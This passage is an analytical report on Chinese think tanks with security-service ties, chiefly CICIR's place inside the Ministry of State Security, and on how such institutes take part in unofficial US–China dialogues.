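# Chinese Think Tanks with Security-Service Ties in Unofficial Dialogues

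## Unofficial dialogues and the Chinese institutes that take part

Unofficial dialogues are meetings at which scholars, retired officials and other private experts from two countries discuss matters of concern to their governments. Dialogues between China and Western countries cover nuclear weapons, cyber attacks, trade and, in recent years, artificial intelligence. The Western participants usually come from universities and private think tanks, while the Chinese participants usually come from institutes that answer to the state. Some of these institutes belong to an intelligence service or work closely with one. The best known is the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a Beijing research institute with ties to the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence agency. CICIR's researchers write for China's leaders, and foreigners who talk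 to them may also be talking to the MSS.

### Track 2 and Track 1.5

Diplomats call formal contact between governments Track 1. A Track 2 dialogue brings together non-officials of two countries. In a Track 1.5 dialogue, serving officials or military officers also attend, usually in a private capacity. Wheeler (2014), in *Track 1.5/2 Security Dialogues with China*, a study for an American defence research centre, found no hard rule for telling Track 1.5 from Track 2, and a dialogue with only a few officials is sometimes still called Track 2. A series of US–China nuclear talks that began in Beijing in 2004 had only a handful of officials on the American side at first, and became a Track 1.5 dialogue as their number grew.

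The term "Track 2" dates from 1981, when Joseph Montville and William Davidson set out the idea in the magazine *Foreign Policy*. Montville, an American diplomat who worked on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, wanted a way around stiff formal negotiations. Davidson headed an institute for psychiatry and foreign affairs. They described Track 2 as "always open minded, often altruistic", though few participants today would claim that much. Participants come to explain their country's policy, push their own views and learn about the other side. Wheeler notes that American delegates often disagree with one another in front of their hosts.

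The Asia-Pacific region had almost no unofficial dialogues on security at the start of the 1990s. By 2008 a monitoring project counted 269 Track 2 dialogues there, on subjects from security to disaster relief. Such dialogues continue between the United States and China. In October 2025 the eighth round of a dialogue on the digital economy met in Beijing, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). The following month more than 30 Chinese and American participants met in Dubai to discuss how to sort AI risks into tiers, according to Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025). CISS is a security-studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Retired officials often take part in these dialogues. The Chinese team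 at a senior-level Track 2 in New York in February 2026 included former deputy heads of the central bank, the securities regulator and the military's international cooperation office, according to Tsinghua CISS's *达巍随团赴美国出席中美高级别二轨对话第三次会议* (2026).

Governments tolerate unofficial dialogues, and sometimes pay for them, because they fill gaps that official diplomacy leaves. For example, the United States knew little about how Chinese strategists saw the nuclear relationship, and officials of the two countries were not discussing it, so Washington sponsored unofficial nuclear talks. According to Pacific Forum (2024), a research institute in Hawaii, the Defense and State departments both backed them. Military contacts between the two countries stopped after the Tiananmen killings of 1989 and resumed only in 1994, and since then each side has broken them off at times to show displeasure. Meetings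 of professors and retired generals are easier to continue during such disputes.

Wheeler adds that the dialogues let participants test ideas that no government has endorsed, explain what worries their side, and train younger analysts. One project produced a shared English–Chinese glossary of nuclear terms, published in Washington and Beijing in 2008. Participants cannot commit their governments, so a government risks little if an idea goes badly. However, counterintelligence and export-control rules can make it hard for participants on both sides to keep up long relationships with their foreign counterparts.

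In *China's International Relations Think Tanks*, a 2002 survey, David Shambaugh argued that as Beijing joined more Track 2 talks, it learned to use them to float proposals and gauge foreign reactions. Institute staff also carried messages that could not go through official channels, tried to influence foreign experts, and regularly brought back information. American sponsors wanted information too, which is why the Pentagon paid for the nuclear talks. Since both sides ordinarily use these meetings to collect information, a tie to an intelligence service matters only because it changes who receives what a participant has said and what else the recipient might do with it.

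### What the non-attribution rule covers

Most traditional Track 2 and Track 1.5 meetings are closed to the press and follow the Chatham House Rule. Participants may use the information they receive, including the other side's arguments, in articles, research or briefings to ministers, but they may not reveal the identity or affiliation of the speakers or of anyone else who took part.

Adam Segal, an American cyber-policy scholar, reports in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Continued Importance of the U.S.-China Cyber Dialogue* (2017) that a Chinese participant belittled the American response to Russian hacking as a few expelled diplomats and some sanctions. He identifies the speaker only by nationality, and adds that the Chinese participants were not speaking as official representatives and differed among themselves. Organisers can also agree to publish more than the rule allows. The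 digital-economy dialogue of October 2025 was off the record, yet its hosts issued a joint text with a list of both delegations.

The rule protects speakers from being identified, but it allows participants to tell a government what was said. A Chinese researcher can send a ministry an unattributed summary of the discussion, and an American can give one to the Pentagon. A confidential memo that matched opinions to names would break the rule, but the people named would have no way of finding out. Anyone who speaks at such a meeting has to assume that the substance of their remarks will be passed on, and can rely only on the other participants' good faith to keep their name out of it.

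### Why an official tie is the normal case

Shambaugh wrote in his survey that no international relations think tank in China was independent, although many claimed to be. With one possible exception, every institute he examined worked under a government ministry, a department of the Communist Party's Central Committee or one of the army's general departments. This pattern came from the Soviet Union, where research institutes served the ministry that owned them. In 1956 Mao was shocked that his advisers had failed to predict the upheavals in Poland and Hungary, and he had Premier Zhou Enlai set up a research institute under the Foreign Ministry, which is now the China Institute of International Studies (CIIS).

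Chinese think tanks have multiplied since then but remain tied to the Party and state. *Chinese Think Tanks in the Xi Jinping Era* (Jargad, 2025), a paper from a research centre in New Delhi, cites a Chinese directory that listed 1,928 active ones by 2022. The system includes registration with the Ministry of Civil Affairs and a supervising body, which has a large say in an institute's agenda and influence. The supervising body's rank also sets the rank of semi-official and university institutes. Of the think tanks examined in a 2018 index, 441 (61 per cent) belonged to universities, 69 to Party and government bodies, 51 to academies of social sciences and 48 to Party schools. Another 36 were classed as "social" think tanks, the closest thing to private ones. The Party's Central Propaganda Department runs the programme for the country's top think tanks, which had 29 members in 2021, only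 two of them non-governmental.

A foreign host therefore learns little from finding out that a Chinese guest's institute answers to the state. CIIS answers to the Foreign Ministry, the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies to the city government, and the Academy of Military Sciences to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), while a professor at Tsinghua works for a state university. All of them are under official supervision, which can include a review of prepared remarks before a meeting, but that does not make them part of an intelligence service.

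A security tie is a documented link between an institute and an intelligence service, ranging from ownership to occasional use. Such ties are less common than official ones, but they are not rare among foreign-affairs institutes. Shambaugh profiled thirteen organisations in 2001, and by a count of his descriptions, five had a link to civilian or military intelligence. He covered the institutes that foreigners interested in diplomacy and defence are most likely to meet. The share is presumably far smaller across all of China's think tanks, most of which are in universities.

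Similar names can also lead writers to attribute a security tie to the wrong institute. Wheeler lists CIIS as reportedly a research arm of the PLA's intelligence department, citing an article by Bates Gill and James Mulvenon, two American specialists on the Chinese military, but adds that not all American experts agree. Shambaugh and Jargad both place CIIS under the Foreign Ministry. Shambaugh also notes that Gill and Mulvenon discuss a different institute, the China Institute of International Strategic Studies (CIISS), which does have a link to military intelligence. The disagreement probably comes from confusing the two acronyms.

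### The Ministry of State Security and the terms of its trade

China's leaders created the MSS in 1983 by merging the counter-intelligence department of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, with the Party's foreign intelligence body, the Central Investigation Department (Greitens 2025, *Counter-Espionage and State Security*). Shambaugh gives 1982, but the specialist accounts agree on 1983. The ministry gathers intelligence abroad through human sources and hacking. At home it has police powers, hunts foreign spies, and watches dissidents and foreign visitors. Joske and Jeon (2025), in *Redesigning state security*, count at least 20 numbered bureaus at its centre, each with its own task, such as counterespionage or intelligence analysis. Below them are provincial departments and city bureaus, which long answered partly to local authorities, until reforms in 2016 and 2017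 put them under the ministry's chain of command. No official organisation chart has surfaced and the published descriptions contradict one another, so Joske and Jeon piece the structure together from sources such as training notices and lists of committee members. The ministry also reorganised and renumbered its bureaus in late 2018 or 2019, so any reference to "the 11th Bureau" needs a date.

The literature on Chinese institutes uses several terms, with different meanings, for the ways an intelligence service can be connected to a person or an organisation. A subordinate institute is itself a unit of the service. Joske and Jeon identify CICIR, for example, as the public name of the MSS's 11th Bureau before the reshuffle. A front is an organisation that the service runs while presenting it as independent. In their account, one MSS bureau historically worked through the China Reform Forum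 and the China International Culture Exchange Center to collect intelligence and influence foreign elites. A subordinate institute that hides its parent is also a front.

Cover is the false or nominal affiliation that an individual intelligence officer uses to hide their real employer. For example, an MSS officer may hold a post at a state newspaper. Joske and Jeon name the *Guangming Daily* as one that the ministry used. It still operates as a newspaper, and most of its staff are journalists.

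People who are not intelligence officers can also do spotting and elicitation. A spotter identifies people worth recruiting and passes their names to the service. For example, a professor who hosts visiting scholars might tell an officer which of them has debts and a security clearance. Elicitation means drawing out useful information in ordinary conversation without openly asking for it. A guest at a conference dinner might deliberately give the wrong range for a missile and wait for the engineer across the table to correct it. The engineer may never notice the attempt.

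An internal report is a restricted-circulation paper that Chinese institutes write for officials and leaders. Writing such papers is routine, including at institutes with no security ties. They can circulate quickly. The day after Shambaugh gave a talk at a research centre of Xinhua, the state news agency, he visited the Centre for Peace and Development Studies, an institute that had links to the army's political department and the MSS. Its staff already had a full typed account of his lecture, stamped "internal reference, carefully protect".

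### The CSIS–CICIR cyber dialogue

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a large Washington think tank, and CICIR jointly ran a series of talks called the Sino-U.S. Cybersecurity Dialogue.

Sources disagree about when the dialogue began. CSIS (2011), in a notice on the fourth meeting, dates the launch to 2010. Rosenzweig's *US-China Cyber Dialogue* quotes a later joint release by the two institutes, which mentions six formal meetings "since 2009" and several informal ones. 2009 is the better date because the joint release came from both organisers and refers to the meetings themselves. CSIS may have meant the year the talks became a regular series, but that is a guess.

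The talks were Track 1.5, with serving officials attending alongside academics and think-tank analysts, and were off the record. In the release, the institutes said they aimed to reduce misperceptions, make each country's approach to cybersecurity clearer to the other, and find areas for cooperation. They listed both points of agreement and unresolved ones. Participants discussed sovereignty, rules of behaviour for states and the use of force in cyberspace. In some sessions they worked through scenarios, with each side explaining how it might respond to a given cyber attack and what it would expect from other states. The press sometimes described these sessions as "war games", which Segal says is inaccurate. *U.S., China Talks Address Cyber-Weapons, Not Cyber-Spying* (Lemos, 2012) reported that the two sides had discussed limits on online attacks and better communication in a crisis, but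 had agreed nothing on cyber-espionage.

The series ran to at least eleven formal rounds. The fourth took place on 30 and 31 May 2011 at CICIR's headquarters in Beijing, and the tenth in Beijing in January 2017. *An Update on U.S.-China Cybersecurity Relations* (Segal, 2017) describes a round in November 2017 as the second that year, which makes it the eleventh by count.

The fourth round has the fullest public record of participants on each side. The American delegation included academic and technical experts and representatives of the departments of State, Defense and Homeland Security. The Chinese delegation included CICIR staff and representatives of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the PLA, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the Ministry of Public Security. The published list does not include the MSS under its own name.

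## CICIR's place inside the Ministry of State Security

In May 2011, CICIR hosted the fourth round of the cyber dialogue at its headquarters. If the institute is part of the MSS, the ministry took part as the host, although no delegate appeared under its name. There is good evidence that CICIR belongs to the ministry, some of it from Chinese state publications. There is less evidence about its exact position since the ministry reorganised in 2018 or 2019, and about what the tie means for an individual researcher.

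### From a Party research office to an institute open to foreigners

Shambaugh traces CICIR's roots to the Chinese Communists' intelligence work during the war with Japan, when they collected information on the American military mission and Soviet representatives at their base in Yan'an. The institute dates from the 1960s, and accounts differ on which Party department it grew out of. Shambaugh names a research section of the International Liaison Department, which handles relations with foreign political parties, as its origin. He also says it is unclear whether CICIR later answered to that department, the Central Investigation Department, or both.

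Joske and Jeon place CICIR's origins in the Central Investigation Department, the MSS's forerunner. They rely on a memoir by former officers of the department, which lists its ten bureaus as they stood around 1965. The 4th Bureau, which they identify as CICIR's predecessor, did open-source research. The officers self-published the memoir in 2013, almost half a century after the period it describes. But they had worked in the department, and other sources, such as officers' biographies, support much of their account of its structure. The memoir is better evidence than Shambaugh's brief remark about the Liaison Department.

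The office became a full institute in 1965, a year before the Cultural Revolution closed China's universities and international relations institutes. CICIR was apparently the only such institute that kept working, at least in part. While others sent their staff to cadre schools in the countryside, CICIR staggered the departures so that a core group stayed in Beijing, and by 1969 it had all its staff back. The Soviet Union had recently invaded Czechoslovakia and fought Chinese troops on the Ussuri River, and China's leaders feared a Soviet attack. CICIR's analysts apparently helped them judge that danger, understand President Nixon's change of policy towards China, and prepare for the visits of Henry Kissinger and then Nixon. Shambaugh takes this from a history by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences.

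In 1980 CICIR became an "open" unit, which allowed its staff to have contact with foreigners. Shambaugh says the purpose was to make intelligence collection easier. He cites a Chinese scholar's book for the change of status, but the motive appears to be his own interpretation. That interpretation is plausible, though an institute that studies foreign countries would also have wanted to meet foreigners for ordinary research.

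When China's leaders created the MSS in 1983, they put CICIR under its administrative and financial authority. CICIR's public history leaves out most of this. Its website dates the institute's founding to 1980 and attributes it to a directive of the State Council, China's cabinet, that called for new institutes of international studies. Outside writers often repeat the date.

### How strong the evidence is

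The US government's best-known document on the subject is *Profile of MSS-Affiliated PRC Foreign Policy Think Tank CICIR* (2011), by the Open Source Center, a government office that analysed foreign media. Every page carries a notice that the Center based the profile only on selected media and had not coordinated it with other parts of the government. The profile therefore contains no secret intelligence and does not give an agreed US government judgement.

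The way the Open Source Center's profile of CICIR became public may have made it look more significant than it was. The *Washington Times* first reported it in September 2011, under the headline "Chinese Think Tank Also Serves as Spy Arm", according to *Chinese Think Tank Profiled by DNI Open Source Center* (Aftergood, 2011). The government did not release the Center's analyses even when they were unclassified, so Americans had to rely on leaks to read them. The leaked profile was mostly a digest of published articles and CICIR's own website.

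The most valuable item in the digest is a 26 January 2009 article in *Liaowang*, a Xinhua magazine, which called CICIR "subordinate" to the MSS and said it supplied the ministry with research and analysis. The Center noted that Chinese media rarely acknowledge the tie. A state magazine had no obvious reason to invent it, so the article carries more weight than the same claim from a hostile source. However, the profile quotes only the word "subordinate" and does not show why the magazine acknowledged the tie.

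The profile also draws on two Hong Kong monthlies that were critical of Beijing. The Center warned that *Cheng Ming* tended to sensationalise and that *Chien Shao* had a similar style. Both magazines wrote that CICIR did intelligence research for the MSS, but they disagreed about its place there. *Cheng Ming* called it the ministry's "Eighth Bureau" in 1996 and 1997. *Chien Shao* replied in 2006 that CICIR had been the eighth bureau of the old Central Investigation Department, and that the MSS's own Eighth Bureau was responsible for following and arresting foreign spies.

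Joske and Jeon's research largely settles this dispute. CICIR was the MSS's 8th Bureau in the 1980s and became its 11th in the 1990s, and the counterespionage bureau then took the number eight. *Cheng Ming* therefore gave an out-of-date number, while *Chien Shao* was right about the ministry in 2006. *Chien Shao* was probably wrong about the earlier period, because the officers' memoir lists the investigation department's 8th Bureau as the science and technology bureau. But the memoir covers only the mid-1960s, and the department could have renumbered its bureaus before 1983.

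Joske and Jeon have separate evidence for each bureau number. For the 1980s, they cite Wu Guoguang, a former state journalist who advised the Party leader Zhao Ziyang. Wu described a roundtable whose guests included Zhou Rongkun, a deputy division head in the MSS's 8th Bureau who was publicly a CICIR researcher. For the 1990s, they cite a 1994 Xinhua bibliography that lists one of CICIR's journals as a publication of the MSS's 11th Bureau.

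Joske and Jeon also found a December 2013 Xinhua photograph of Fu Mengzi, then a vice president of CICIR, giving a talk. Partly hidden text behind him gives his title as deputy chief of "a ministry's research bureau". The text does not name the ministry, which is suggestive because an ordinary ministry has no reason to leave its name off a poster, but the photograph alone would prove little. Joske and Jeon conclude that "Research Bureau" is CICIR's name inside the MSS.

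Three of these items, from 1994, 2009 and 2013, come from Xinhua or its magazine and do not rely on the Hong Kong press or Western officials. Together with Wu's account, they make it very likely that CICIR was a bureau of the MSS from the 1980s until at least 2013. In this report's terms it was a subordinate institute, and "affiliated" understates the relationship.

Most of the evidence for the period since the reorganisation is secondary. Joske and Jeon still describe CICIR as an MSS bureau in 2025 but found no source for its current number. Several of the other bureau numbers they traced now have new functions, so CICIR may no longer be the 11th Bureau, although Wikipedia's article on Yuan Peng, a former CICIR president, still uses that number.

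CSIS, which ran the cyber dialogue with CICIR, also describes the tie openly. Its web page *Contemporary International Relations*, about CICIR's main journal, calls CICIR a top think tank "under the Ministry of State Security". Elsewhere it uses "affiliated", "linked" and "state security-backed" for such institutes, but these terms do not indicate different degrees of closeness between CICIR and the ministry.

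### Who pays and who reads

The phrase "Soviet-style intelligence organ" comes from Shambaugh's 2002 survey, although some writers attribute it to the US government. The Open Source Center's profile of CICIR credits him with the phrase but omits his condition, presenting him as arguing that CICIR essentially is such an organ. Shambaugh wrote that it would remain one for as long as the MSS paid most of its bills and the Party's foreign affairs leading group was its main customer. He had just written that the institute was suffering a "major identity crisis" over whether to be an intelligence agency, a more independent think tank, or some combination. The passage was about what CICIR would need to recover its former standing, including younger staff and a high-level patron, which it had lacked since Premier Li Peng.

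The foreign affairs leading group, a committee of senior leaders, coordinated China's foreign policy. Jiang Zemin, then China's leader, had chaired it since 1997. An office of about 25 professional staff served the group, commissioned studies from the institutes and managed the flow of documents and intelligence to the Politburo. The Party leadership used most of CICIR's work. According to Shambaugh, CICIR had always been bureaucratically subordinate to the leading group, while the MSS came to administer and fund it.

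Shambaugh knew the institute well from years of dealing with it, but he gives no budget figures and cites no source for the claim about its funding. The claim is still consistent with the evidence that CICIR was a bureau of the ministry, since a ministry would normally fund its own bureau.

His account of a change in 1999 is harder to reconcile with the other sources. He writes that CICIR and the foreign affairs office both moved back under the Party's Central Committee that year, which could mean that CICIR left the MSS. But elsewhere in the survey he lists CICIR under both the MSS and the Party office, and the *Liaowang* article and the photograph of Fu Mengzi are both later than the move. The transfer probably changed who gave CICIR its assignments but left its staff and funding with the ministry.

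The South Korean China specialist Lee Seong-hyon wrote in *China's think tanks* (2020) that CICIR is under the MSS and, in one view, also under the Party's foreign affairs group, which Xi Jinping then headed. Lee adds that such "dual jurisdiction" is not exceptional in China, because every state body also answers to the Party.

CICIR mostly produced current intelligence, or quick analysis of events as they happened. Shambaugh says that much of it prepared Chinese leaders for meetings with foreigners. The institute wrote biographies of the foreigners, summarised the political situation in their countries, and compiled their statements about China and Taiwan. In 1996 *Cheng Ming* described a larger operation, in which CICIR translated extracts from the foreign press for the MSS and produced two restricted bulletins for senior officials, one every ten days and the other every three or four.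 It said the ministry then compared reports from secret sources with CICIR's open material before sending intelligence to the Politburo. These details come only from a sensational magazine, but checking secret reports against published ones is a normal use for an open-source research bureau.

It is harder to tell how much the leaders valued this work. Shambaugh thought that CICIR's influence had declined since the mid-1990s, as senior analysts retired or died and the Foreign Ministry came to dominate foreign policy. A Chinese forum in 2006 still ranked it sixth among the country's most influential think tanks, reportedly on measures such as the number of policy consultations and reports it had supplied. Lee wrote that most policy reports have to go through officials in the General Office of the Party's Central Committee before they reach China's top leader, while CICIR is known to have a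 separate channel. He mentions an internal CICIR report, which became news in May 2020, warning that hostility to China after the coronavirus outbreak could lead to confrontation with the United States. The leak shows that CICIR was writing for officials on major policy questions, but not whether they acted on its advice.

The institute has been large for decades. Shambaugh counted more than 400 staff in about 2001, including 150 senior fellows, when the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies had about 80 full-time staff. The Open Source Center reported 380 researchers and administrators in 2011. Lee put the number of researchers at about 400 in 2020 but noted that CICIR's website listed 300. The United States was its main subject. The Open Source Center found that 53 per cent of the foreign affairs articles in CICIR's main Chinese-language journal between June 2009 and December 2010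 dealt with the United States or US-China relations.

### Presidents who moved to the ministry

Geng Huichang was president of CICIR from 1990 to 1993 and then went to work at the MSS, according to Hong Kong newspapers. He was Minister of State Security from 2007 to 2016. Lu Zhongwei, who was president of CICIR when Shambaugh wrote his survey, later became a deputy minister. *Personnel Changes at the PRC's Organs for Taiwan Intelligence Analysis*, a 2023 paper from the Global Taiwan Institute, a Washington think tank, dates his time in that post to 2011 and 2012. The Open Source Center missed his case in its August 2011 profile, where it reported finding no senior MSS official other than Geng who had worked at CICIR.

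Lee observed that people in China rarely move from think tanks into government office. Two CICIR presidents rose to the top of the MSS, which would be unusual for an ordinary think tank. If CICIR is a bureau of the MSS, their moves look more like promotions within one organisation.

The Center also looked for CICIR leaders who had previously worked at the ministry and found none. This is weak evidence that there were none, because a Chinese official's public biography would probably leave out a post there. Shambaugh wrote that all of CICIR's leaders in 2001 had "lengthy and shadowy careers in the intelligence service", but he did not describe those careers.

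The profile also notes that nearly half of the senior leadership had taught or studied at the University of International Relations in Beijing, which Shambaugh says Zhou Enlai established in 1964 to train intelligence personnel. Their ties to the university varied. Cui Liru, president from 2005, had been a visiting scholar, while Yang Mingjie, then a vice president, had earned his master's degree there before joining CICIR in 1991.

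Yuan Peng is the former CICIR president whom Americans are most likely to have met. He took a doctorate in world history in 1997 and spent most of his career studying American politics. He was a visiting scholar in Washington at the Atlantic Council in 1999–2000 and the Brookings Institution in 2003–2004. He directed CICIR's Institute of American Studies, became a vice president, and took over as president some time after 2018.

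While president of CICIR, Yuan joined the board of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers. In NTI's announcement, its chief executive, Ernest Moniz, welcomed him, and CICIR was described as "a Beijing-based research institute for international studies". The announcement did not mention the MSS, although the Open Source Center's profile had been public for years. Yuan's page on NTI's website, *Dr. Peng Yuan*, now lists him as a former board member but still describes him as CICIR's president. Neither page gives the dates he joined or left.

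In February 2023 a media report claimed that Yuan had become a deputy minister of the MSS under the name Yuan Yikun. According to Wikipedia, the claim came from a Hong Kong outlet, and the *New York Times* and the Singapore newspaper *Lianhe Zaobao* cited it, so all three apparently rely on one source. The Global Taiwan Institute wrote that year that nobody had independently verified the appointment, and in 2025 the Wikipedia article still attributed it to media reports. The earlier moves by Geng and Lu make the appointment plausible, but it remains unconfirmed without an official notice or a document linking the two names.

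Yang Mingjie succeeded Yuan in mid-2023. CICIR made no formal announcement, which is normal for Chinese intelligence bodies. The Global Taiwan Institute inferred the date from Yang's titles. He was still using his previous one in late June, and CICIR's website listed him as president in early July. No later change of president is known, but one could go unnoticed for some time because CICIR does not usually announce them.

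Before 2017, Yang specialised in arms control and Asia-Pacific security. He was a visiting scholar at Harvard in 1994–95 and a visiting researcher at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, in 2000. From 2017 to 2023 he ran the Institute of Taiwan Studies, another Beijing institute with reported links to the MSS. The Global Taiwan Institute saw his appointment at CICIR as a sign that Beijing wanted CICIR to do more work on Taiwan.

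### What CICIR says of itself, and what its researchers are

In 2011 CICIR's website presented CICIR as an ordinary policy institute. The site listed 11 research institutes and eight centres, on subjects from Latin America to crisis management, and said CICIR offered master's and doctoral degrees. It also said CICIR took government commissions and submitted its findings to unnamed "relevant government departments". A department of international exchanges invited foreign scholars, kept in touch with embassies and arranged visits abroad.

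CICIR also published a list of its foreign visitors. In March and April 2011 they included the American ambassador, Jon Huntsman, and former president Jimmy Carter. In December 2010, a CICIR vice president discussed the Korean peninsula with a senior official of the Japanese Foreign Ministry's intelligence service.

"Subordinate institute" describes CICIR more accurately than "front," which suggests that its research is only a disguise. Its website did not mention the MSS, which could justify calling it a front, but CICIR does not pretend to be independent of the Chinese state, and anyone who looks into its background can learn of the tie. Shambaugh, who called CICIR an intelligence organ, also wrote that China's international relations institutes, including CICIR, were serious professional research institutions.

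None of this shows that an ordinary CICIR researcher is an intelligence officer who recruits and runs agents. Zhou Rongkun and Fu Mengzi held positions in both the ministry and the institute, but both were managers. If CICIR is a bureau of the MSS, its researchers presumably work for the ministry too, but it is unknown whether they all hold its ranks, receive its training or take its operational orders. Intelligence services employ many analysts who never handle a secret source. Before 2018 the MSS gave foreign collection to other bureaus, including one for officers without official cover and another for those who worked from embassies and state media. CICIR was its research bureau, so its scholars were more likely to be analysts.

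Some accounts allege that CICIR also collects intelligence. A 1997 study published by Taiwan's government claimed that CICIR gathered intelligence on the island's diplomacy. *Intelligence Online*, a Paris newsletter, reported that three CICIR researchers had gone to Ukraine to "glean social and political information" about Ukraine and Georgia. The Open Source Center repeated the story but dated the trip to October 2007 and the report to March of that year, so at least one date must be wrong. Even if the trip took place as described, it could have been ordinary research, because scholars also travel to the regions they study to learn about their politics. *Intelligence Online* made a more serious claim, that the Chinese diplomat Gong Xiaosheng had trained at CICIR as a "strategic agent" and reported to both the Foreign Ministry and the MSS. Its profile of Gong offers no supporting evidence,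 and none of these accounts describes a CICIR researcher recruiting an agent.

Researchers also leave CICIR for ordinary academic jobs. Yan Xuetong, one of China's best-known scholars of international relations, was a research fellow there in 1982–84 and again from 1992 to 2000, and earned a doctorate from Berkeley in between, according to the World Economic Forum's *Yan Xuetong*. He later ran the institute of international relations at Tsinghua University. Shambaugh named him among the talented analysts CICIR had lost and wrote that many others were desperate to leave. Former staff can therefore work at universities with no security ties of their own, and having worked at CICIR does not show that someone still works for the ministry.

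CICIR staff still write for foreign readers under the institute's name. *Li Yan*, an author page on the China-US relations website China-US Focus, lists Li as director of the CICIR president's office and includes a March 2026 article on American pressure on allies. An article in one of CICIR's journals is weaker evidence that its author is connected to the institute, because the journals also publish outsiders. In the Open Source Center's survey of the main Chinese-language journal, CICIR researchers wrote only 26 per cent of the articles, while scholars at other leading universities and think tanks wrote 36 per cent.

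## Other institutes and the different kinds of security tie

CICIR is the clearest example of a subordinate institute. Foreigners in unofficial dialogues also meet Chinese experts from organisations whose links to an intelligence service are looser or better hidden. The MSS runs some as fronts, and its officers also use the names of genuine institutes as cover. A visitor to a front may be talking to an intelligence officer, but most staff at the genuine institutes are the scholars they appear to be. Military intelligence has its own think tanks. Some university centres employ retired officers and diplomats but have no documented tie to any service.

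### Four tests

Four questions help to identify what kind of security tie, if any, an institute has: who owns it, who funds it, where its leaders worked before and after their time there, and whether intelligence officers have used its name.

Ownership is the most important kind of tie, because an owner appoints an institute's leaders and decides what it works on. Public records of ownership are also easy to falsify. Every Chinese think tank needs a sponsoring body, and a security service can hide its role by having another body appear as the sponsor.

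Few Chinese institutes publish their budgets, so outsiders usually have to infer who funds them. The Centre for Peace and Development Studies, for example, stated in a brochure that its main funder was the China Association for International Friendly Contact, which brings retired foreign officials and officers to China. Shambaugh concluded that the centre's money came largely from the MSS and the army's General Political Department, because the association appeared to have links to both. That inference is reasonable, but no published accounts confirm it.

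A leader's career is useful evidence of a security tie mainly when it includes a known post in a service. An official biography that lists no such post proves little. In *Everything We Know about China's Secretive State Security Bureau* (The National Interest, 2017), Peter Mattis, an American specialist on Chinese intelligence, judged that the heads of the MSS's Shanghai bureau had risen inside the ministry because he could find no public data on their careers. That reasoning works for people already known to run an MSS bureau, but a think-tank director's biography may be thin for reasons unrelated to intelligence work.

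Evidence that officers have used an institute's name usually comes from criminal cases. It is often the best documented of the four, but it shows the least about the institute, since an officer can print the name on a business card without asking anyone there.

### The Shanghai academy and the Taiwan institute

The Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences (SASS) and the Institute of Taiwan Studies in Beijing have very different results on these tests. SASS is a large research body founded in 1958. The Institute of Taiwan Studies officially belongs to the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), SASS's national equivalent.

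The Shanghai city government owns SASS and provides most of its funds, according to the academy's website. FBI agent Stephen Green quoted the site in *Criminal Complaint* (2017), an affidavit for the arrest of Kevin Mallory, a former American official who sold secrets to Chinese intelligence. Green also called SASS a leading think tank and distinguished academic institution. Shambaugh described it as a scholarly body that did little policy work except on Taiwan. Neither Green nor Shambaugh names a leader of the academy who came from the MSS or later joined it.

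SASS therefore looks like an ordinary city institution on the first three tests, but not on the fourth. Green wrote that since at least 2014 the FBI had assessed that the Shanghai State Security Bureau, the MSS's city branch, used SASS employees as spotters. The FBI also assessed that the bureau's officers had used the academy's name as cover. The evidence for the use of SASS as cover is stronger, because a man who met Mallory in Shanghai presented himself as working for SASS. Green gave no example of a SASS scholar acting as a spotter, and the affidavit only had to show probable cause for an arrest, so the spotter claim is supported only by the FBI's assessment.

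SASS is probably not unusual in this respect. Mattis wrote that MSS units across the country commonly use local academies of social science as cover. He described the ministry's provincial and city bureaus as almost small intelligence services, with wide freedom to pursue sources. A local bureau would naturally turn to research institutes in its own city, especially in the years when the same local government had some control over both.

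The Taiwan institute's ties are harder to establish because the sources disagree about who owns it. Shambaugh listed CASS, the government's Taiwan Affairs Office, the Party's leading group on Taiwan, and the MSS as having administrative and budgetary authority over it. He called it the principal organisation for current intelligence on Taiwan. The signs he gave of its MSS links included its location beside the University of International Relations, which trained intelligence staff, and the several employees who came from that university.

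*China's Espionage Against Taiwan (Part II)*, a 2014 article in China Brief, a newsletter from the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, went further and identified the institute as the public face of the MSS's 15th Bureau, which ran the ministry's operations against Taiwan. It cited one Hong Kong newspaper and one Singapore newspaper. *China-Espionage and Cover Organisations*, a short unsigned note from the Centre for China Analysis and Strategy, adds that Taiwan's National Security Bureau had privately reached the same view. Taiwan's service has good reason to study the institute, but a private opinion relayed by an unnamed writer is weak evidence.

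The Global Taiwan Institute was more cautious in 2023, writing that no authoritative source had ever confirmed the link and that the MSS "reportedly" supplied the Chinese institute's money and staff. The claim that a former director, Jiang Dianming, had headed the 15th Bureau came from a single uncorroborated source.

The leaders' careers are better evidence. The institute's deputy director customarily succeeded the director, but in 2017 the post went to Yang Mingjie, an arms-control specialist from CICIR with little reputation in Taiwan studies. In 2023 he returned to CICIR as president. These moves are easier to explain if one ministry manages both institutes. However, Zhu Weidong, who reportedly replaced him, had been deputy director for years and had earlier worked at the Taiwan Affairs Office, which fits the idea that the institute answers to several bodies.

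China Brief reported that academic cover had let Ministry of State Security officers travel to Taiwan and receive foreign visitors. It cautioned that this was not necessarily improper, since the officers may only have wanted to gain background by meeting people. If the institute is itself a bureau of the ministry, these officers were its own staff.

The Taiwan institute therefore probably belongs with CICIR rather than SASS. Shambaugh's account and Yang's career make some kind of MSS tie very likely. The institute's status as a numbered bureau remains unproven, because no Chinese state source is known to have acknowledged it, as *Liaowang* did for CICIR.

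### Fronts: the China Reform Forum and the culture exchange centre

The tests are hardest to apply to a front, because the service has falsified the public information they rely on. The best-documented example is the China Reform Forum, a Beijing think tank that presented itself as reform-minded and close to the leadership. The Australian analyst Alex Joske, co-author of the study of the ministry's bureaus, examined the forum in his 2022 book *Spies and Lies*. In an interview of the same title, he told Kuo (2023) that the MSS's Social Investigation Bureau had run it since its founding.

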